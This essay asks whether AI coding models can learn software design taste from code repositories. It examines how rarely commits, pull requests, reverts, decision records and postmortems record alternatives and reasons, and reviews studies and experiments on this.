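# Can design taste be learned from code repositories that rarely record reasons?

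## Design taste and what a code repository keeps

In software engineering, design taste is the ability to choose, among options that all work, the one that will serve best in its context. Programmers discussed taste long before AI wrote any code. In *A manager's main responsibility*, apenwarr (2008) wanted anyone in charge of a program's architecture to have it, because an architect who can point out mistakes before they cause trouble has already earned the salary. The subject comes up much more often now that language models write software. These models are trained on huge collections of text and learn much of their programming from public code. That code shows which design was chosen, but seldom what else the programmers considered, why they decided as they did, or how the decision turned out, so it is an open question whether a machine-learning system can acquire taste from it.

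Beyond the Prior's June 2026 blog post *Why LLMs (still) lack taste* defines taste in nearly the same terms, as the ability to pick the best of several correct options. For software, it adds a rough rule that when two pieces of code both pass their tests and run fast enough, the better one is whichever will cause less pain six months later.

### One machine or several

The same post gives a small example in which a team has to put a website online. Programmers now often describe the computers they want in text files, which a tool such as Terraform reads and acts on. *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, called infrastructure as code, as fundamental to cloud computing. In the example, one file specifies a single machine, and another specifies several copies of the site behind a load balancer, which receives each visitor's request and passes it to one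 of the copies. In both set-ups, the pages load, the forms save and every test passes.

Whether a site should run on one machine or several depends on its traffic, budget and staff, which are outside the files. A chess club with forty visitors a day and one volunteer is better off with one machine, which costs less and has fewer parts that can fail. If it fails, an evening's downtime does little harm. A ticket seller whose visitors all arrive in the same ten minutes needs several machines, the money to rent them and someone who knows how to run them.

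Correctness cannot settle the choice between the two set-ups, because both do what they should. Code can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz had seven models write Terraform files for 17 scenarios and found that valid syntax and security were largely separate properties. But a security hole is a defect that the tests missed, whereas the single machine is the right choice for some sites. Formatting is easier to settle than the number of web servers, because a team can decide once how to indent and name things and let a program enforce it, but no single number of servers suits every site. In *Code reviews*, Kravcenko describes a team that signed a one-page style document and then ended arguments about style by pointing to it.

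Personal preference is harder to separate from taste. In *What is "good taste" in software engineering?*, Goedecke prefers processing lists with the ready-made operations "map" and "filter" to writing out loops, because the ready-made operations rule out a class of counting errors. Other engineers prefer loops because a loop's speed is easier to predict and its steps are easier to change. Goedecke concludes that the two camps weigh engineering values differently, and that good taste is the ability to adopt the values that fit the project. By this definition, an engineer who insists on near-perfect uptime for an internal dashboard has bad taste if that makes the system too hard for any junior colleague to follow, however skilled the work. Reviewers can test any objection with a question relayed on the podcast Oxide and Friends: is something wrong with the code, or would I just have written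 it another way?

So taste is judged by how well a choice serves its purpose, a standard outside the chooser. But nobody can apply that standard without knowing the context. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang imagines asking an AI agent for a command-line calculator. If the agent also builds a test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data, the user will think it has gone mad. But if the user makes the same request, word for word, and means to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the test suite would be negligent.

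### Commits, pull requests and reviews

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Most projects keep that history with Git, which GitHub's glossary describes as an open-source program for tracking changes in text files. GitHub is a website where people host and discuss repositories. The history is made up of commits, each of which is a recorded change with a short message by its author.

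Suppose the chess club's site crashes on the evening tournament entries open. A member files an issue, a note in the project's public list of bugs, requests and tasks. A volunteer makes a separate working copy of the files, adds a load balancer and a second machine, and saves the work as two commits. The volunteer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the changes into the main version. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, reads the altered lines and comments on them in a process called code review, then merges or declines the proposal. Reviews also catch ordinary errors. In a story for beginners in Salesforce's *Discover collaboration within GitHub*, Ali fixes one bug but introduces another, which Sally spots before the merge.

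Some commits are refactorings, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines as changes to internal structure that make software easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". The tests give the same result before and after, so a refactoring shows that someone preferred the later of two working versions. This is about as clear an example of design judgement as a repository contains.

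Come back to the chess club a year later. The repository holds a file that describes two machines and a load balancer, a commit message along the lines of "Add load balancer", and perhaps a link to the issue. Three things are likely to be missing:

- **Rejected alternatives.** The volunteer may have considered one larger machine, or a waiting page for the busy evening. Neither ever became a commit. The choice set, meaning the options that were open to the person who chose, is therefore unknown.
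- **Reasons.** The treasurer had capped the monthly bill, and the volunteer already knew how to run load balancers from a day job. Such constraints, along with the alternatives and the arguments about them, make up the design rationale.
- **Later consequences.** The second machine may have saved the next tournament or sat idle all year. The evidence is in server logs, invoices and people's memories.

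These gaps are only partial. A refactoring preserves both the old and new versions, some commit messages explain the change, and a later commit that undoes an earlier one records a kind of consequence. But the missing information can determine whether a change is right. A tech lead writing for freeCodeCamp describes a proposed change that looked clean but was wrong for reasons the code didn't show. The schedule for moving to a new version of the system was in a six-month-old chat thread, and the rule that new work should use that version was in the lead's head.

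### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The volunteer could have written down the treasurer's limit but didn't. Other knowledge is hard to write down even when a person tries. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of a cyclist, who can keep their balance without being able to say how, or even while holding a wrong theory of it. Similarly, people can recognise a familiar face even though any description they could give of it would fit millions of others.

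Polanyi argues that teachers can pass on a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Instruction always leaves a gap, and the pupil closes it by an effort of intelligence, discovering something the teacher could not say. Medical students who have read lists of symptoms still cannot diagnose until they have practised at the bedside under guidance. Software engineers report much the same of taste. Griffith (2026), in *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?*, finds that taste has no courses or taxonomy and that people learn it only through apprenticeship, working near those who have it and absorbing it from reviews, design arguments and the occasional "no, not like that".

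Code records the choices experts make, even when they cannot explain them. *How to learn taste* (Young, 2026) therefore goes too far for code when it argues that training AI on text is book learning, which leaves out whatever experts could not put into words. Polanyi's pupils also learned more from examples than from rules, but they had a teacher who told them when they made a mistake.

### Naur's argument

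The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the strongest case that a program's text is not enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are by-products. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, someone who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

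Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's personal advice. In several major cases, group B overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

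Naur's general argument is that to fit a new demand into an old program well, a programmer has to see which existing part it resembles. He holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria, any more than the resemblances between faces, tunes or tastes of wine. A given change can usually be made in many ways, "all correct", but some extend the design naturally and others don't fit it. In his view, only someone with the theory of the program can tell which are which. Naur also described the gap of rejected alternatives four decades ago. He argued that even simplicity is a comparison between the actual text and other texts that would have done the same job, which exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding.

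One objection is that newcomers often take over old code. Naur agrees, and says they manage it by working closely with people who already have the theory. Once the last of those people leave, he calls the program "dead", even if it runs for years, and says that rebuilding its theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". A few lines later, he says only that such a revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. This milder claim is the believable one. A newcomer's theory can differ from the founders' and still guide good changes.

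Naur also has little evidence for so broad a conclusion. He relies on a few experiences, either his own or reported to him by people involved. These concern knowledge of a particular program, while taste is supposed to carry over between projects. And criteria that nobody can state might still be learned from examples. Software can recognise faces, an ability Naur thought no set of criteria could capture. But it learned from photographs labelled with the right names, and a repository has no comparable labels identifying good designs.

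### How a code model learns

A code model is first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of code, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t, where xₜ is the token at that position. The sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If seven in ten set-ups that begin in a certain way go on to use one machine, the ideal predictor gives that choice a probability of 0.7, whether or not it was a good choice in those seven. Beyond the Prior calls the result "perfectly mediocre code".

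Imitation means training a model to reproduce the choices found in its data. Text prediction already imitates everyone who wrote the training text, so developers usually follow it with a narrower round of training on requests paired with answers they consider good. This round uses the same calculation, so any improvement in taste comes from the people who selected or wrote the answers. If an expert chose a load balancer because of traffic figures that are not in the request, the model is trained on the choice without the reason for it.

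In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the easiest score to obtain is a test-based reward, which depends only on whether the program passes automated tests. This reward can take a model beyond its examples, since any passing solution earns it, even one no human has written. But the two web-server set-ups both pass and earn full marks, so the reward gives the model no incentive to switch from whichever it already favoured.

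A reward model can rank two working designs, which tests cannot do. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability that they prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Those scores are then used to train the model that writes the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). However, the scores are limited by what people knew when they made the comparisons. Someone who sees two Terraform files and no traffic figures can only say which looks better.

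Beyond the Prior concludes that fine-tuning and RLHF taught models to match typical good code, and that no model, however large, can learn from code alone why it was written that way, because the code lacks the necessary context. This is right when the information is truly absent, but repositories contain many hints. For example, a chess club's project will probably mention chess, and a model might guess from that how much traffic to expect.

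Whether a model can reproduce the choices that competent developers usually make in situations like those in the record is therefore a separate question from whether it can choose well where no precedent fits, such as when a chess club has just agreed to host a world championship on a volunteer's budget. Goedecke compares engineers with bad taste to broken compasses, which still point north if you stand in the right spot. A model that could only reproduce typical choices would likewise look sound on typical projects, and its weakness would show only on an unusual one.

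## Audits of the reasons found in commits, issues and reviews

How much a model can learn about reasons from public projects depends on how often, and where, developers write them down. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* for 63 commits, 12 or 13 from each of five widely used Java projects: Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, Retrofit and JUnit4. For each commit, they collected the message and everything else they could link to it on GitHub, including issues, pull requests, review comments and comments in the code it changed.

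Two annotators then independently read the 339 documents and excluded 48 that concerned other changes. In the remaining 291, they marked each sentence that gave one of nine kinds of reason. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.58 to 0.79 as they refined their rules, and they discussed the remaining disagreements. Only 253 of the 2,602 sentences gave a reason.

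| Kind of reason | What it covers | Commits with it anywhere (of 63) | Commits with it in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the developer wants to achieve | 61 | 60 |
| Need | Why the change is necessary | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives | Options that developers discussed but did not build | 9 | 0 |
| Selected alternative | The option they picked | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | Evidence that the change works | 2 | 0 |
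| Side effects | Unwanted effects to avoid or limit | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity stage | How finished the change is | 1 | 0 |
| Constraints | Limits on how to make the change | 0 | 0 |

The ninth kind, dependency, did not appear anywhere either. Sun and colleagues calculate their commit percentages from the 62 commits that had any reason. The one they left out, a JUnit4 commit, had an empty message and added only to-do notes. Of all 63 commits, 54.0% have a stated need, rather than the 54.8% given in the paper.

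A goal is often close to what the code already shows. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to add a function that accepts a custom status code, which a programmer could see from the new lines. It is much harder to guess the matching need, which is that tests could not check successful responses other than the standard one. Alternatives are even rarer, and the nine commits that have them include four from OkHttp, four from Spring Boot and one from JUnit4. No commit message mentions any alternatives, so a model given only the code and the messages would find no rejected options for these 63 changes.

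When a commit has no recorded alternative, the developer may have considered one without writing it down, or there may have been none to consider, as with a typo fix. The sample is also small. If the 63 commits are treated as a simple random sample, a count of nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 25%. The five projects are also not typical of public code. They have many users who file issues and ask questions, whereas a weekend project with one author may have no issues at all, and deleted projects can't be audited. The researchers also excluded the largest changes because these often mix several purposes, which may have removed the redesigns that developers argue about most.

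Sun and colleagues did not search mailing lists, meetings, chat or architecture decision records (short documents that each explain one design decision), and they found no public chat channel for any of the five projects. They cite a study by Soria and colleagues, who found that meeting notes preserved only part of the reasoning behind software decisions. So the audit measures what an outsider can find in the usual places on GitHub, and developers may well have had reasons that they only said aloud.

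### A dropped protocol in OkHttp

OkHttp is a library that Android and Java programs use to communicate over the web. In one of the 63 commits, a developer deleted the code that supported ALPN, an extension that lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use over an encrypted connection. The commit message gives only the goal, dropping ALPN support. Anyone who read only the message and the deleted lines might conclude that ALPN was a bad idea.

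The reasons are elsewhere, in a comment in the changed file and in two issues. The comment mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. In both issues, developers explain that a function in the encryption library was not safe to call from several threads at once, and that it caused crashes. In one issue they also discuss alternatives, such as small workarounds in the code until a permanent fix for Android became widely available.

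Dropping ALPN therefore made sense while many phones had the faulty version, but it would make less sense as the fix spread. An engineer would need to know this before copying the decision in another project. Sun and colleagues later built a tool that gathers such scattered reasons.

The example also shows how much the counts depend on the categories. The Android bug limited what OkHttp's developers could do, so it could reasonably count as a constraint, yet the annotators recorded no constraints. The categories overlap by design, and the annotators may have recorded some limits under "need".

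### The Linux kernel's out-of-memory killer

The guidelines for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by contrast ask developers to explain in the commit message why they want a change. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied the commit messages for one kernel component, the out-of-memory killer. When a machine runs out of memory, this component frees some by picking a running task and forcing it to stop. The researchers chose it as a best case, arguing that if they could not find good reasons there, the prospects elsewhere would be poor.

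Three annotators labelled 2,234 sentences from 366 commit messages as decisions, rationale or supporting facts, sometimes giving a sentence more than one label. They found some rationale in 98.9% of the commits and in about 61% of the sentences in an average message. In *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) later used the 774 sentences that state both a decision and its rationale, about a third of the total.

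The annotators were generous, though. They took words such as "fix" or "cleanup" to imply a reason, so even the sentence "Unify it." qualified. The final dataset also keeps a label if any one of the three annotators assigned it. When the researchers ran the 774 sentences through a program that tags the grammatical roles of phrases, it found a cause or purpose in only 214. Some of the misses were errors, such as a plain statement that removing a call would make the code easier to read. But another missed message only announced a fix and contained little sign of a cause or purpose.

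The Java audit found a goal for 97% of commits and the Linux audit found a rationale for 98.9%, but these are different measures. The Java figure falls to 54% for the narrower question of why a change was necessary, and to 16% if only the commit message counts. The Linux annotators had no label for rejected alternatives, so their 98.9% doesn't measure how often developers recorded the options they chose between.

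The share of commits that give reasons also varies greatly with local habits. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) covers 1,593 student commits. Of the messages that students wrote at the command line, 67.6% gave no motivation for the change. When the students used a modified application that nudged them to explain their changes, 76% of their messages stated what they had changed and why. *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) reports rationale in 84.9% to 94.3% of commits in four further kernel modules. Those figures come from a classifier trained on the out-of-memory labels, which presumably also learned to count a bare "fix" as rationale.

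An average over public code therefore depends heavily on which projects are included. If half of all projects explained every change and the other half explained none, the average would be 50%, even though no project explained half its changes. If a model were trained on all of them, its training data would include many explained decisions about freeing memory in an operating system, but perhaps hardly any about how many web servers a chess club needs.

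### Declined pull requests

Rejected alternatives are recorded most clearly when someone has built them. A declined pull request can contain a complete design that a maintainer turned down, sometimes followed by the reason. However, maintainers and contributors also close pull requests for many reasons other than rejecting the design.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 declined pull requests that developers had made with AI coding agents. In 59 of them (64.1%), nobody left an explanation. Five existed only to trigger automatic checks. Only three recorded a judgement of taste with its reason; reviewers objected to the design in two and to needless complexity in one. For example, they found that one proposal bypassed the project's own mechanism for converting data into a storable form, and that another did what existing themes could do more simply.

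*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found far fewer unexplained closures among 326 unmerged bug fixes. Of these, 4.0% had no comment or explanation, and another 4.6% had no reviewer engagement. Maintainers rejected 4.9% after review and revision. *PatchTrack* (2025) examined closed pull requests that involved ChatGPT and found that 10.6% were closed for undocumented reasons and the same share duplicated other work. The studies used different samples and categories, and their results, from 4.0% to 64.1%, vary too widely to support a general rate.

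Contributors also abandon their own pull requests, and *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) examined why. In 45.8% of cases they had trouble dealing with the maintainers' comments, and in 22.6% they had waited for a review that never came (a case could have several causes). A training set that treated every unmerged pull request as the worse design would therefore contain many false labels.

Accepted pull requests may be a better source. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 214 of the 475 merged pull requests changed between submission and merging, which leaves an earlier version to compare with the one the maintainers accepted. Many of these edits concern tests, documentation or formatting, so someone would have to pick out those that changed the design. Sun and colleagues found reasons in only two of their 14 sets of review comments, although those two supplied three of the audit's 20 sentences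 about alternatives.

### Reverts

A revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one, is the most direct record of a choice that turned out badly. *End-to-End Rationale Reconstruction* (2022), by the same researchers, describes an unusually full example from the out-of-memory killer, where the history preserves the failed design, the reason it failed and what replaced it. Two commits had raised a task's priority, which conflicted with another mechanism in the kernel, so a developer reverted them. The next commit avoided the problem by giving the work of reclaiming memory to a dedicated thread. A later one let ordinary programs request that the kernel reclaim a dying task's memory.

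Few commits are later reverted. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found that kernel developers reverted 2.81% of handwritten patches and about 0.3% of those made with the help of tools. The handwritten patches that were reverted lasted a median of 60 days. A kernel revert usually comes with an explanation, because anyone who wants to undo a change in the main version has to submit a new patch and justify it.

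Other projects are less strict. To collect examples of faulty code, *ReDef* (2025) started from 6,257 reverted commits and discarded about half, mostly because the developers had not given a clear enough reason for the revert. It also separated reverts that concerned a defect from the rest. Reverts prompted by a change of mind about design would usually fall into the second group, so that group would be valuable for studying taste even though it is of no use for predicting bugs.

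### Tracing a bug to its cause

Most repairs are not reverts. In the projects behind *ReDef*, reverts made up only about 13% of the commits that fixed something. Usually a developer changes a few lines and moves on, and someone who wants to know which earlier decision caused the trouble has to work it out. Since 2005 researchers have mostly done so with SZZ, a method that takes its name from its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It has three steps:

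1. Find the commits that fix bugs, by matching them to reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix removed or altered, look up the last earlier commit that touched it.
3. Drop any commit that cannot be the cause, such as one from after the date of the bug report.

The commits that remain count as the causes. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* by searching 19.6 million commits for messages in which developers named the commit that had introduced a bug. On 1,115 such fixes, the original method found 69% of the true causes (its recall), but only 39% of the commits it returned were true causes (its precision). A variant that keeps only the most recent candidate had 66% precision and 57% recall. The first step also has a problem, since only 11% of the fixes the researchers validated referred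 to a bug report.

The Linux kernel allows a much larger test, because since 2013 its developers have added a "Fixes:" line that identifies the faulty commit. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of fixes and faulty commits linked this way, and all six had precision and recall between 40% and 60%. Better filtering would not prevent some of the failures. SZZ could not trace 17.47% of the fixes because they only added lines, which leaves no old line to look up, or for similar reasons. In over 13% of cases, the faulty commit and its fix had no file in common. In one such case, a developer changed a constant used by several files but forgot to adjust one of them, and the later fix changed only that file.

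Lyu and colleagues also cite work by Herbold and colleagues, which found that about half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, because people had filed improvements and other requests as bugs. If these mistakes were independent of the tracing errors, and the original method traced bug fixes to their causes with 39% precision, only about one link in five would connect a real bug fix to its real cause.

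AI agents have since made the tracing much more accurate. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave the coding agent Claude Code 79 Java bug fixes and the history of each project up to the fix. They removed any clue to the commit that introduced the bug from the fix messages and let the agent choose how to search. In about 80% of runs, it looked through the commit history first and then opened individual commits. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.771, against 0.392 for the original SZZ on the same cases.

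The researchers then examined the 22 cases in which at least one of the agent's three runs disagreed with the developers' labels. They judged the agent wrong in six, the label wrong in seven, and the other nine ambiguous or incomplete. In four of those nine, one commit had introduced a flaw that did no harm until a later commit changed how the program used the code, so either commit could count as the cause. With four labels corrected and twelve unclear cases removed, the agent's score rose to 0.938, which suggests that linking a fix to its cause is nearly a solved problem for clear cases.

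But even a correct link between a bug and a commit doesn't show whether the design was good. Suppose the chess club's volunteer mistyped an address while adding the load balancer. The repair would count against that commit even if using two machines was the right choice. If the second machine instead ran perfectly but sat idle all year at the club's expense, there would be no bug to trace back to the commit.

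## Design documents and postmortems as a source of reasons

Some projects keep architecture decision records, proposals for changes to a programming language, or postmortems, which are accounts of failures. These documents could explain why a team paid for a second machine, or record that the machine sat idle. All three usually give more reasons than a commit message does, but each leaves out different information.

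### A decision, a proposal and a failure

The programmer Michael Nygard popularised architecture decision records (ADRs) in a 2011 blog post. Nygard's template has a title, a status such as "accepted", and sections for the context, the decision and its consequences. A short public example comes from adr-tools, Nat Pryce's program for writing ADRs. In a 2016 record, Pryce explains why the tool consists of shell scripts, which are small programs that string together standard Unix commands. The context is that the tool only has to create text files and make small edits to them. The expected consequences include no Windows support and having to handle differences between Linux and macOS.

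A reader can learn from this record that the job was simple enough to justify a simple tool, and what Pryce was willing to give up for it. But the record mentions no other language, so a reader can't tell whether Pryce considered Python. Some templates have a section for alternatives, including the one that *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends to research groups. The consequences in the record are also only forecasts, and the one about Windows was too pessimistic. The project's installation guide later explained how to run the scripts on Windows 10 through a Unix-style shell.

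Python's developers discuss major changes to the language in Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). In their guidelines, they ask authors to list the ideas they rejected and explain why, partly so that people don't keep suggesting them. In PEP 572 (2018), Chris Angelico, Tim Peters and Guido van Rossum introduced the operator `:=`, which lets a programmer name a value in the middle of an expression. They rejected the alternative spelling `as` because it already had a different meaning in three kinds of Python statement, and the arrow `->` partly because `:=` had a much stronger tradition, going back to Algol 58. They also decided against a plain `=` because it is too easy to confuse with `==`, which tests whether two values are equal.

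PEP 572, the proposal for Python's `:=` operator, is close to ideal material for learning taste because it gives several workable options, a choice, and a reason for each rejection. However, supporters of the winning option wrote all of it, and it doesn't cover how well the operator has served programmers since Python 3.8 introduced it in 2019.

Rejected proposals stay public too, but the reason for a rejection may have little to do with the design. Van Rossum's PEP 3103 proposed adding a "switch" statement to Python for choosing between many cases. He rejected it himself after a quick poll at a 2007 conference showed no popular support for it. Python gained a related but more powerful statement in 2021.

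The third example is a postmortem by GitLab, a company that hosts repositories. On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer trying to repair the standby copy of a database accidentally deleted the main database's data. The company estimated the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The regular backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and the warning emails had never arrived. Staff restored the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier, while testing a way to spread the database's load over several machines.

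The postmortem includes the later consequences that the other two documents lack. It also describes an option GitLab had passed over, turning on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. Staff had assumed the other backups were enough. But a postmortem covers the consequences of only one set of choices, and only after those choices have gone wrong.

### How often projects keep decision records

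Decision records are rare in public code. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for Markdown files with names and locations typical of such records. After removing false matches by hand, they found 921 repositories with at least one record. About half of these held only one to five, which suggested to the researchers that many teams had tried keeping records but had not adopted the practice. The number of repositories with records was growing every year. Where teams used records more systematically, two or more people contributed to them over a longer period. The search would have missed records in wikis, private documents or other file formats.

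*Architecture Decision Records* (De Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 921 repositories. Of 5,800 records, about 3,674 (63%) already had the status "accepted" or an equivalent when someone first added them. For those records, the file's history can't show the team weighing a proposal, though the team may have done so in a meeting. The researchers also compared the use of records with measures of project quality, such as how quickly developers resolved issues, and found mostly small correlations. These are weak evidence either way, because a team may start writing records when its project is already in trouble, which would hide any benefit.

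People tried to record design reasoning long before ADRs. Around 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised issue-based information systems (IBIS) for planning and policy debates. The notation's three main parts are issues, positions that answer them, and arguments for or against each position. For the chess club, the issue might be how to keep the site running on the evening entries open. The positions would be two machines, one larger machine or a waiting page, and the treasurer's limit would be an argument against the first two.

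This notation would capture all the missing rejected alternatives, but someone has to sort every remark into the right category and link it to the others while the discussion moves on. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs*, cite Jonathan Grudin's explanation of why such systems failed to catch on. The people who make a decision have to record it, while those who maintain the software later get most of the benefit. The records were still needed, since 74% of respondents in a survey they also cite said they forgot the reasons for their own design decisions.

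Coding agents usually start each session with no memory of the project, so developers now leave instructions for them in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Language models split the files into 341,852 statements and classified them. By their count, 74.0% of directives gave no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories with such files cited an incident or other evidence for any rule. A file might therefore forbid the interface from using the database directly but not explain what happened when it did.

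The rules may also describe the code inaccurately. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when developers wrote them down, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Broken rules make it harder for an agent to decide whether to follow the file or the code, but they are valuable for studying taste because they record a design the team wanted but didn't have. A model that learned only from the code would learn to imitate the design the team didn't want.

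### Reasons written after the decision

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that nobody will ever design software by deducing each step from the requirements. Clients don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover many relevant facts only while building, and then have to change earlier decisions. Even if they had all the facts, they couldn't keep all the details in mind. Circumstances change, people make mistakes, and designers arrive with favourite ideas from earlier projects. A document that presents a design as the orderly result of its requirements is therefore a reconstruction.

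Parnas and Clements nevertheless wanted designers to write it. They compared it to a published mathematical proof, which is usually very different from the first proof its author found. Readers want to understand the result and don't need to relive its discovery. Parnas and Clements also asked designers to record every alternative they had considered, and why they had considered and rejected it, so that maintainers could look up the reasons years later.

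A reconstructed reason can be sound. If the treasurer's limit rules out a third machine, it does so whether or not the volunteer thought of the limit at the time, and a model that learns to connect small budgets with small set-ups has learned something true. But someone defending a finished decision will tend to pick the arguments that favour it and describe the alternatives at their weakest, so a model trained on such documents would probably see too few close decisions.

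In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) points out that a record written later may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it apart from a rationalisation. Automatic checks don't solve this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records and ran them through a format checker. The checker rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the content or timing of records, or falsified them.

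### What postmortems leave out

Writers of postmortems know the outcome, which changes how they judge earlier decisions. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Fischhoff told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, but asked them to answer as if they didn't know. They still rated that outcome as more likely than did participants who hadn't been told how the war ended.

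Before GitLab's accident, testing the backups was one of many jobs that nobody had got round to. Leaving it undone looks like an obvious mistake in hindsight, but the postmortem can't show how reasonable it was to do other work first. Many companies ask for "blameless" postmortems, in which the writers assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. This encourages people to report what they knew at the time, but they still know the outcome when they write.

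Companies also choose which events get a postmortem. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) lists common triggers, including downtime that users notice, any loss of data, and problems that take too long to fix. A design that wastes a little money every month, or makes each new feature take a week longer, meets none of them. Gradual waste like this is a large part of what design taste is supposed to prevent.

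Postmortems also leave out the designs that didn't fail. Suppose 900 websites use a load balancer and 100 don't. In one year, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second have a serious outage, and each outage leads to a postmortem. Load balancers then appear in 60% of the postmortems, and a model trained only on these might rate load balancers as dangerous. But only 6.7% of the sites with a load balancer had a serious outage, compared with 40% of those without one. Calculating these rates requires knowing how many sites used each design, and no collection of postmortems contains that information.

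Postmortems are better evidence of how a failure happened than of how common it is. GitLab's postmortem shows step by step how a version mismatch led to missing backups, and engineers elsewhere can check for the same fault without knowing how often it occurs. A model could learn from such an account which weaknesses to look for, but not how much effort to spend on each.

### Experiments on whether written reasons help

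Zhao and colleagues tested whether design discussions help language models repair code. They built DRMiner, a program that searches issue discussions for proposed solutions and the arguments for and against them. They gave three models 61 bugs from Flink, a system for processing data streams, and counted the repairs that exactly matched the developers' own.

| Model | Exact repairs without design text | With text found by DRMiner | With text marked by experts |
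|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 19 | 21 |

These gains are large, but they don't show that reasons help. Zhao and colleagues define a design rationale as a solution together with any arguments about it, so the models received descriptions of the fix, sometimes without any argument. A model given the fix is more likely to produce the same change. Scoring only exact matches adds to this advantage, since a different repair that worked equally well would count as a failure. The experiment didn't test the arguments alone.

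A more recent experiment, *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), gave coding agents design constraints extracted from code review discussions in six projects. One constraint, from the web framework Django, is that a file-locking function should catch only one specific error. Catching every operating-system error would also pass the tests but could break existing programs. The agents first wrote a fix, then revised it after receiving the relevant constraints.

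With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of fixes that violated at least one constraint fell from 37.15% to 30.80%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. For every model except GPT-5, the revisions also lowered the share of fixes that passed the tests. Part of the improvement may come from having a second try. Some constraints also came from reviews of the same change the agent was trying to reproduce, so the agent had access to criticism that the original developer received only after submitting a version. Three language models judged the violations by majority vote, which agreed with human experts in about 81% of the cases checked.

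Past decisions from other changes would be a fairer test, because a developer could have known about them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) presents DesignLore, a system that collects decisions from old reviews of the kernel's memory-management code and supplies them to agents that review new patches. Its developers found that similar design problems often recur in unrelated patches, and the system reviewed designs better than existing coding agents. Memory management is a favourable case, though, since kernel developers argue about their designs in public and at length. Most projects would have far fewer old decisions to retrieve. Irrelevant decisions can also hinder an agent. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for testing agents' use of project history, treats old pull requests that only superficially resemble the new task as noise.

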